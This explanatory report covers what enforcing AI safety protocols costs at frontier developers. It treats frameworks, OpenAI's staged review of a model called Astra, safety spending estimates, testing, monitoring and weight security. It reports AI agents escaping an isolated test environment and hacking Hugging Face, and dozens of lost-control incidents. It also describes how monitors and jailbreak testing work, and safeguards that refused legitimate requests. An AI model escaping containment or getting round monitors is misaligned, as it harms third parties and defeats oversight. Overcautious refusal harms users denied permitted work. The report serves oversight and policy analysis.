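# The cost and organisation of enforcing safety protocols at AI developers

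## What does it take to enforce a safety protocol at an AI developer?

An AI safety protocol is a rule for limiting the harm that an AI model could do. It may require the model's developer to run a test, install a safeguard, report an incident or stop work. Companies began to publish such rules in 2023, and legislators have since turned some of them into law. Carrying them out takes staff, computing power and time, as well as someone with the authority to insist when the work is slow or unwelcome. The cost depends on what the rules require and on who can make a company follow them.

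The rules apply mainly to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. To define these developers precisely, US state bills often combine a high threshold for training computation with a minimum revenue or computing cost, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules. The European Union sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models individually.

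Compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models, dominates a frontier developer's costs because the company pays for it at every stage. Training a large model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers need more chips for experiments, most of which never lead to a product. Answering customers' questions, which engineers call inference, also takes chip time. Salaries are high too, but they do not rise with each question. Safety work uses the same chips, so testing reduces the time available for training or sales.

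### What a safety framework contains

Developers set out their protocols in a safety framework, a public document that also states which levels of risk trigger them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. According to the paper, a good framework is built around an if-then rule. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, its safeguards must be correspondingly strong, and if they cannot be, the developer pauses.

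The other parts support that rule. A risk threshold describes the capability, for example the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, show whether the model has reached that threshold. Safeguards limit what users can extract from the model and what it can do on its own. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers and monitoring its use. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's controls. The developer also commits to reporting test results and serious incidents, and states when it will withhold a model or stop developing it.

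Those halting conditions are a weak spot. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies qualified what they said about pausing development with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and left it unclear who would make the final decision. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. But the wording matters for enforcement, because nobody can hold a company to "as appropriate". Legislators have also been reluctant to require halting. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 included a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, but CSIS found that this duty is missing from the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

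### One model's path through the rules

In August and September 2026, OpenAI applied the strictest part of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to a model called Astra, and it published enough for outsiders to follow the sequence. The last two rows of the table below extend beyond the company.

| Step | Who acts | What someone must pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Safety staff draft it; an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the reasoning | Specialists' time |
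| Testing the model | Evaluation staff | Chip time, new tests, expert attackers |
| Holding back work | Research and security teams | Engineering, idle or reassigned chips |
| Judging the safeguards | Safety staff report; the advisory group assesses | Monitoring, attempts to break the safeguards |
| Deciding on release | The advisory group recommends; company leaders decide; a board committee oversees | Sales forgone during the wait |
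| Checking from outside | Independent testers, government agencies | Fees, secure access, staff to support the testers |
| Answering a breach | Regulators, attorneys general, courts | Investigation, lawyers, penalties, court-ordered changes |

OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet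 a Critical standard.

Testing starts with automated evaluations and moves on to slower work by experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in the model's training data, so staff built a new set from recent ones. Experts also had Astra try to break into a real browser and a real operating system, supervising it for safety but giving no hints. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke into a test build of the browser after 29 hours and into the official release after 12 more. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level.

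OpenAI then paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It kept a large training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

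Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this satisfied the halting rule. The 2025 framework contained no Critical standard for safeguards. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI was therefore writing the standard that would let it resume the work it had to halt.

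The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and a model acting without authorisation. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious requests more reliably. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor. To guard against unauthorised actions by the model, the company relied on training and monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each fragment of text it produces and pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems, which examine its reasoning and actions. Staff should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring required roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. It later extended similar monitoring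 to customers who use Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The advisory group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient, and the company released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first public warning. By then, outside testers had also examined the model. Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking skills; SecureBio, a nonprofit, assessed biological risks; and four private firms attempted jailbreaks. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's own finding, and OpenAI kept the stricter classification. These tests covered the model and its safeguards. Checking whether a developer has paused work as it claims would require an audit of the company's records.

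A safety failure can lead to a lawsuit. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra, by OpenAI's account, played no part. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control over agents during testing but disclosed 27 to the public (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the state's unfair-competition law. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

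### Promises, contracts and laws

Most of the steps above began as voluntary promises, which a company can rewrite. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Many readers had taken the early versions as a commitment to pause if necessary, whatever competitors did. The person who led the 2026 rewrite conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, and defended dropping some old requirements as good for safety. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

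A contractual duty is harder to abandon, because the other party can insist on it. OpenAI took on something close to one in October 2025, when it needed two states' attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring as a more conventional business. It signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and accepted similar terms from Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions in the two agreements. The one it values most requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not any shareholder's financial interest, when they decide on safety and security. A Stanford law professor explained in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that, under the deal, the existing safety committee of the nonprofit that oversees the company has the right to control safety procedures and halt a release. But such a duty depends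 on the other party's willingness to act, and a worried customer or employee would normally have no standing to enforce it.

A legal duty binds every company within the law's scope, whether it agreed or not. Unusually, California's SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish their own frameworks, then lets the state fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear exactly what counts as a violation. In the first dispute, in February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with a coding model, and the company denied it (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, Fortune, 2026).

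An awkward side effect of a law of this kind is that the more precisely a company writes its promises, the more easily it can break them. OpenAI now keeps two documents: the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the baseline requirements of the California and EU rules, and the Preparedness Framework, for practices that may go further. The Frontier Governance Framework contains a rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. The instruction to halt *development* is in the Preparedness Framework, so it is at least doubtful that OpenAI could be fined under SB 53 for breaking it. More general laws may still apply. Bonta's suit rests partly on the argument that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive, which applies to voluntary promises as well as compulsory ones.

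### Four kinds of cost

The first kind of cost is safety research, which looks for ways to make models less likely to cause harm or to detect when they might. The second is the safeguards and security a company needs around a particular model: monitoring, isolated test environments and protection of the weights. The third is checking by the company's own evaluators and by outsiders. The fourth is revenue the developer loses, rather than money it spends, when a rule delays a product.

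These costs grow in different ways. One company can publish a research result for every other to use, so developers need not each pay for the same research. Each developer must pay for monitoring on its own chips for as long as the model runs, and that cost rises with sales. The cost of checking recurs with each important model. Delay may cost little more than interest if customers wait, or years of income if they sign with a competitor.

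The cost of enforcement can range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to billions, as the following examples show, based partly on invented round numbers. One part of OpenAI's automated attempts to jailbreak Astra took an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip or its equivalent, excluding the compute used by the attacking models. At $2 an hour, that is $400,000. If monitoring costs 20% of the inference it covers, as at OpenAI, a company that spends $10 billion a year on inference would pay $2 billion a year to monitor all of it, or $200 million to monitor only the riskiest tenth. Delaying a product that earns $500 million a month by one month defers more revenue than most testing would cost. A programme of $100 million a year, modest for one large developer, would cost $1.2 billion a year across twelve developers, or $1 billion at a single company over ten years.

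A figure in the billions means little unless readers know which costs it covers, for how long and for how many companies. It also matters whether the figure includes things the developer would have paid for anyway. A developer would protect its weights from theft even without a safety rule, because they are its most valuable property, and it would train its models to follow instructions more faithfully because that makes them easier to sell. The total cost of safe operation includes such spending, but the cost of enforcement is only what the company would not otherwise have spent, which is much harder to find in its accounts.

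## How much is spent on AI safety now?

Nobody has a reliable total for what frontier developers spend on safety. Outsiders have had to rely on indirect evidence: whether a public promise was kept, counts of staff and papers, and the accounts Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. The most direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute during one week of July 2026. Together with the company's accounts, this suggests that Anthropic may be spending several hundred million dollars a year on compute for safety work, and perhaps as much as $1 billion.

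### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later it disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said the team never received anything close to 20%.

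They said OpenAI divided up its compute every quarter in an ordinary budgeting process, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for "flex" capacity. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests, even though its total compute never came near the promised level. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the team lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

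Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote under his own name after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". In November 2023 the other leader, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Sutskever lost his influence when Altman returned. Most of the sources thought the shortage grew worse after that, but one disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

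OpenAI's exact promise is harder to establish. According to one of Kahn's sources, the company never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

The promise also referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount, while the company's total kept growing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by that date, used 100 in the following year and then tripled its use every year. Over four years it would use 4,000 units, and a team that received its full 20 units would have had 0.5% of the total. These numbers are invented, but at any fast-growing company, a pledge worded this way amounts to a shrinking share of the company's compute even if the company keeps it.

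A second account came in April 2026 from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's long New Yorker investigation of Altman, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, they reported that the Superalignment team had received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Old chips do less work per hour than new ones, so a share measured in chips would overstate what the team could do. A share of 1–2% would fit the most back-loaded reading of the pledge, but OpenAI closed the team in the first of the four years, so the team could not have received the large final instalment.

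OpenAI has answered its critics more by describing how it organises safety work than by giving figures. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that, after the resignations in 2024, OpenAI said it had moved the superalignment researchers into its wider research division so that they would not work in isolation. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote at the time that safety work had to increase to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. In 2026 Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

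The reported percentages are consistent with this, but they describe one team during 2023 and 2024 and can't be used to estimate OpenAI's safety spending today. For example, the monitoring that OpenAI built for Astra would not have appeared in the Superalignment team's budget. Once a company spreads its safety researchers across other teams, outsiders have no single budget to ask about.

### Counting people and papers

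In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated how many people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). She counted about 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short critique of the column. Olson described her estimate as rough.

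The average hides large differences between developers. Mentat gives about 200 people for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If those figures come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. Mentat's main objection is that Olson did not define "safety", which can cover jobs as different as research on controlling models, attempts to break their safeguards, content moderation and policy. A count of full-time safety staff also leaves out people who work on safety part of the time, such as an engineer who spends a third of her week on filters for harmful requests.

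Headcounts give a rough idea of the wage bill. Assuming each of the 373 safety staff costs $1 million a year, the four companies together would spend about $373 million on them, which is small beside their computing bills. But a team's size is becoming a poorer guide to how much work it does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reported that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A safety team of 50 with plenty of compute for AI agents may now accomplish more than a team of 100 without it.

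Publications are easier to count than employees. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He gave the titles to a Google language model, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then classified each item as safety or non-safety and fitted a curve to show how each company's safety share changed over time.

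| Developer | Items counted | Years covered | Trend in the safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 | 2016–2025 | Rising |
| Anthropic | 86 | 2021–2025 | Falling clearly |
| Google DeepMind | 233 | 2023–2025 | Rising slightly |

The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, because the company has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. He suggested that its product teams might have begun to publish more. Readers commenting on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* offered another explanation: Anthropic puts many of its safety papers on a separate website, which Finke's program had not searched. He agreed to include that site in a second version.

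Another comment raised a problem that a better search would not fix. Developers seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it, but they can share much of their safety research at little commercial cost. Safety's share of publications will therefore tend to exceed its share of the work. Google DeepMind's figure is also distorted in the opposite direction, because the company publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. Finke's uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly do, so his data can't support a firm ranking. He called the connection between his measurement and what he wanted to know "dubious", and the comments support that judgement.

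### Anthropic's compute and its accounts

Anthropic could measure its safety work directly, using records that outsiders do not have. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three indicators for frontier developers, covering how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. In the first results, safety work accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

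One week is a short period for measuring safety's share, because the percentage changes whenever a large training run starts or stops, even if the safety teams' work stays the same. If safety uses 6 units out of 100 and a new training run adds another 100, the share falls from 6% to 3%. Anthropic also decided itself what to count as safety. It plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. This would help with errors and selective counting, but it would not settle what counts as safety.

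Compute is also an incomplete measure of effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic pointed out that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not show how much the company puts into safety overall. For example, a researcher who spends a month examining a small model for signs of deception uses little compute but still earns a full salary. The 6% is a share of research and development compute, which presumably excludes the systems that watch for misuse by paying customers.

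Converting the percentage into dollars requires the company's accounts, which became public when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that the company had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its operating loss for the six months was $693 million, so its total operating costs were about $17 billion, of which compute and infrastructure made up a little over half.

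Only part of that compute went into research. Li Gan, who has modelled a compulsory computing share for safety, infers from the filing that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went on things other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research and development, it came to about $6.5 billion in six months, and 6% of it would be about $390 million, or nearly $800 million a year. Applying the 6% to the entire compute and infrastructure bill gives about $540 million for the half-year, or a little under $1.1 billion a year.

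These estimates indicate only the scale of spending. They depend on the assumptions that one week in July was typical of the six months before it and that an hour of compute for safety costs as much as any other hour. They exclude salaries and probably most of the cost of safeguards for customers, and may include work that Anthropic would have done without any safety rule. Even if they are wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the compute bill for safety at one large developer would be between about $400 million and $2 billion a year.

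Spending on AI safety can also rise without any increase in safety work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion that quarter, but its costs grew faster and it made an operating loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic blamed the $567 million loss mainly on two items. One was $5 billion of compute rented under short-term contracts, which cost far more than similar compute booked years ahead. A safety team that used the same number of chips as before would have looked more expensive in any quarter when the company had to rent them this way. Hours on a standard chip are therefore a better unit than dollars for comparing one year with another.

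Rijo reports that Anthropic has made even larger commitments for the future, signing purchase agreements and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. One percent of that is almost $9 billion, spread over many years. A small change in the share spent on safety would therefore involve more money than all the salaries in Olson's count.

Anthropic does not appear to be short of cash. It had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $62 billion before fees. Its estimated spending on safety compute for a year is less than 1% of the cash it already held.

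An investor cannot work out how much a developer spent on safety from its revenue or total compute bill. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, though it could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic. Safety spending is spread across all of these categories. For example, a safety experiment uses research compute, a misuse filter uses other compute, and an outside tester's fee falls under everything else.

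Anthropic also wrote the filing and the safety indicator for different readers. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic used the filing to present itself as a normal company and played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company has a reason to play this down to investors, who may see such costs as lost profit, and a reason to emphasise it when publishing a safety indicator for the public. Neither document shows how much Anthropic would spend if safety and profit clearly conflicted.

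### Money from outside the companies

Foundations and governments also pay for safety work, mostly through research grants. Of the four kinds of cost, research is the easiest for outsiders to share.

World totals that include these funders are much less reliable than the company figures. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an entry in an online wiki, puts global spending on AI safety at about $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, against more than $100 billion of investment in capabilities. According to the entry, the numbers depend heavily on how safety spending is defined. Another model on the same wiki starts from about $500 million.

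The accounts above give some reason to doubt the wiki's total. If Anthropic uses $800 million to $1.1 billion of compute a year for safety, that alone would account for most or all of the wiki's range, before counting salaries, other developers or grants. Either the wiki's estimate is too low or out of date, or Anthropic counts as safety a great deal that the wiki would leave out. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

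Company gifts complicate the count further. The other main item behind Anthropic's third-quarter loss was a non-cash charge of $2 billion for its donation matching programme, through which the company adds to charitable gifts. That is more than the wiki's figure for all safety work worldwide. How much of it will support AI safety depends on which charities receive it. If some of them work on safety, anyone adding up the world total could count the money twice, as company spending and as philanthropy.

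### Why the figures disagree

Estimates disagree partly because some count chips and others count people, papers or dollars. But two accountants with full access to the same company could also reach very different answers, because much of the work serves several purposes. For example, the Superalignment team's experiments on how a weaker model can control a stronger one may help people supervise systems more intelligent than themselves, but they may also help a developer get better results from its next product.

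The table below shows how much the choice can matter for an imaginary developer that uses 1,000 units of compute, 840 of them on work that nobody would call safety.

| Work | Units | Reason to leave it out | Safety share if it and the rows above count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on detecting deception in models | 20 | Hardly any | 2% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 30 | The results also guide capability research | 5% |
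| Training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 50 | Customers want a reliable product | 10% |
| Monitoring customers and AI agents | 60 | It also catches fraud and ordinary faults | 16% |

The developer could truthfully publish any figure from 2% to 16%. It could raise the figure further by dividing by research compute alone, which excludes the chips that serve customers.

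In November 2026, two groups of researchers tried to separate safety work from capability work more strictly. They wanted to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies may use for capability research, so they needed a definition that would be hard to evade. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts compute as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. It puts misuse filters in a separate category. Under this rule, the imaginary developer would have to remove the 50 units of instruction training, and probably some of its testing, from its safety total.

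Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a similar view in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly, and they would rather label harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. That makes sense for a limit on capabilities, where a company gains by relabelling its work as safety. The same rule is a poor way to measure safety spending because it is designed to err towards underestimating it.

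A second drawback for that purpose is that Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little compute as negligible. Such work may well be negligible for slowing AI progress, but safety research often uses little compute, as Anthropic noted about its own 6%. An account of safety spending would have to add the salaries and outside fees that a limit on chips can ignore, and report work with mixed purposes on a separate line instead of assigning it all to one category.

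## What would thorough safety work cost one company?

For a developer about the size of Anthropic, thorough safety work would cost somewhere between half a billion and eight billion dollars a year, before counting sales lost to delay. The total depends mostly on how much compute the company gives its safety researchers and how much of its models' activity it monitors. No developer has published itemised costs. Some items have a known price, others can be estimated from a known quantity such as hours of chip time, and several have neither a known price nor a known quantity.

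### Researchers and their compute

A safety research programme spends less on salaries than on compute. At $1 million a person, a safety team of 200, about the number Mentat gave for OpenAI, costs $200 million a year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to have had about 170 safety staff between them in March 2026. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, its estimated $800 million of safety compute would come to more than $4.5 million per person. Engineers outside the safety teams probably used some of that compute, which would lower the figure, but a new safety researcher still seems to cost more in compute than in pay.

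The cost of an experiment depends mainly on the size of the model under study. Suppose a team trains a model to hide an unwanted behaviour, then tests whether its detection methods can find it. Using 1,000 chips for four weeks, at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, would cost about $2 million, so $200 million would buy a hundred such experiments. If a larger model needed 10,000 chips for the same period, the same budget would buy ten. Using small models saves money, but methods that work on them may fail on the large ones the company sells.

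It is hard to say when a company has done enough safety research. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, so its estimated spending on safety compute was about 4% of that. If a company spent $15 billion a year on research computing and gave 20% of it to safety, the figure in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, it would spend $3 billion a year on safety compute. Each member of a 200-person team would then have $15 million of compute a year, and the company might run out of researchers with good uses for it.

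### Testing models

A round of testing requires chip time, expert supervision, new test material and sometimes human volunteers. Developers publish the results but seldom the cost. The automated part is cheap by the industry's standards. OpenAI's 200,000 chip-hours of jailbreak attempts against Astra would cost $600,000 at $3 an hour, or $400,000 at the $2 assumed earlier for an A100.

Tests of long tasks cost more, because a company learns little from one failed attempt. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each try, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one success, the company must make enough attempts to bring that chance below 5%. That takes 59 attempts if the model succeeds one time in 20, and 299 if it succeeds one time in 100. At an illustrative $1,000 of compute per attempt, testing 50 tasks would cost about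 $3 million for the first success rate and $15 million for the second.

Some attempts also need an expert to supervise them. Astra was supervised for all of the 41 hours it took to break into both versions of the browser. Fifty-nine attempts of that length would require 2,419 hours of supervision, more than one person's working year, and 299 attempts would require over 12,000. At $300 an hour, another invented figure, supervision for one target would cost about $730,000 for 59 attempts or $3.7 million for 299. One expert could perhaps watch several attempts at once, but might miss something.

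Studies with volunteers instead measure how much the model helps a person who could not otherwise do the task. Researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and compare how many people in each succeed at a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. The cost depends on how small a difference the researchers need to detect. If 10% succeed without the model and 20% with it, they need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. If the model raises success only to 15%, they need about 680 in each. Paying every volunteer for 40 hours at $50 an hour costs $800,000 in the first case and $2.7 million in the second, not including laboratory space and supervision.

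A test also stops being able to measure improvement once a model scores 100% on it, as Astra did on ExploitBench. Twenty engineers working for three months on new tests would cost $5 million, at $1 million per engineer per year. As models improve, the tests need harder targets and longer tasks, which make them more expensive to both build and run.

Under these assumptions, a full round at the lower standard costs about $13 million. This includes $3 million for fifty long tasks and $3.6 million for supervised attempts on five hard targets. The rest covers the smaller volunteer study, the new tests and the automated jailbreaks. At the higher standard, with the larger volunteer study, twice as many new tests and ten times as many jailbreak attempts, a round costs about $50 million.

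The annual cost depends as much on the number of testing rounds as on the price of each. Developers often use a model internally before selling it, so a test just before release comes too late to catch harm from internal use. Testing a new internal version every month would take 12 rounds a year and cost about $156 million at the lower price. A company could save much of that by running the automated tests on every version and bringing in experts only when the scores jump, but it would then rely on the automated tests to show when experts are needed.

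### Running the safeguards

The cost of monitoring depends on how much inference a company runs for its customers, and estimates of what Anthropic spends on this inference vary widely.

Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated its gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%. On revenue of $11.6 billion, that would put the direct costs of serving customers at about $6.5 billion for the quarter. Li Gan infers from the filing that at least 73% of compute spending went to other uses, in which case serving customers would have taken at most $2.4 billion of it over two quarters. Gross margin may include costs other than compute, but those probably don't explain so large a gap, and the filing is the better guide because it reports actual spending. Compute for serving customers would then be about 15% of revenue, or roughly $10 billion a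 year at the third quarter's rate of sales.

For a company that spends $10 billion a year on inference, each percentage point of monitoring costs $100 million. Monitoring everything at OpenAI's rate of 20% would cost $2 billion. The company can pay less by applying a cheap check to everything and an expensive one to whatever looks suspicious. If the cheap check costs 1% as much as the inference, and 5% of activity goes on to a second check that costs as much as the inference, the total is 6%, or $600 million. With these illustrative percentages, the second check accounts for $500 million of the total, so the share of activity passed on can matter more than the price of the first check.

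People must also respond to the alerts. A rule like OpenAI's, which gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a serious problem, requires someone on duty day and night. There are 168 hours in a week, so filling one seat continuously takes at least four people, or about five allowing for holidays. Ten seats would need 50 people and cost $20 million a year at $400,000 per person, a small fraction of the compute bill.

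Safeguards also cost the company sales when they interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could flag permitted activity as misuse and slow or stop a customer's task. Anthropic was reducing interruptions in new versions of its Fable and Mythos models, after criticism that the first versions refused too many legitimate requests. It promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. If interruptions drove away customers worth 1% of Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter rate, the company would lose about $680 million a year, more than the cost of the two-stage monitoring in the example above. A more accurate filter could therefore pay for itself, even if it used more compute.

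### What the Security Levels require

A thief who steals a model's weights bypasses all of these safeguards. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five Security Levels for weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the scale to the research ideas behind the models. These ideas are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, messages and employees' heads, and a short conversation may reveal one.

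| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for protecting research ideas | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, disk encryption | Slight |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attacks | Access by job role, managed phones, staff training | Slight |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | No personal devices for research, divided networks, screening of new staff | Noticeable |
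| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel rules, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere | Changes how the company operates |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-style vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site | Security takes priority over convenience and availability |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security-conscious companies in defence and other regulated industries already maintain measures like those at SL3. SL4 and SL5 represent "a fundamentally different mode of operation" and may require government help. A developer could protect different assets at different levels. If it thought thieves were more likely to go after its weights than its research ideas, it could hold the weights at SL4 and the ideas at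 SL2, which would spare its researchers many of the restrictions.

In a talk (*Security*, 2025), Lisa Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a long way from the top of this scale. Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from the main developers. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* likewise concluded that neither developers nor data centres could stop a capable state from stealing weights.

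A company cannot buy a certified solution. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that the security standards most data centres use were not designed for AI training. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft analysis of the gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in July 2026. The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) lists presentations on standards for both SL3 and SL5, so common requirements are being developed.

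### The SL5 standard and a secure data centre

The task force published a first draft of its standard in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They expect a company to need such protection most when it is close to fully automating AI research. Rijo reported that Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus on 2 November that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Eight days later, the company said it had met that definition.

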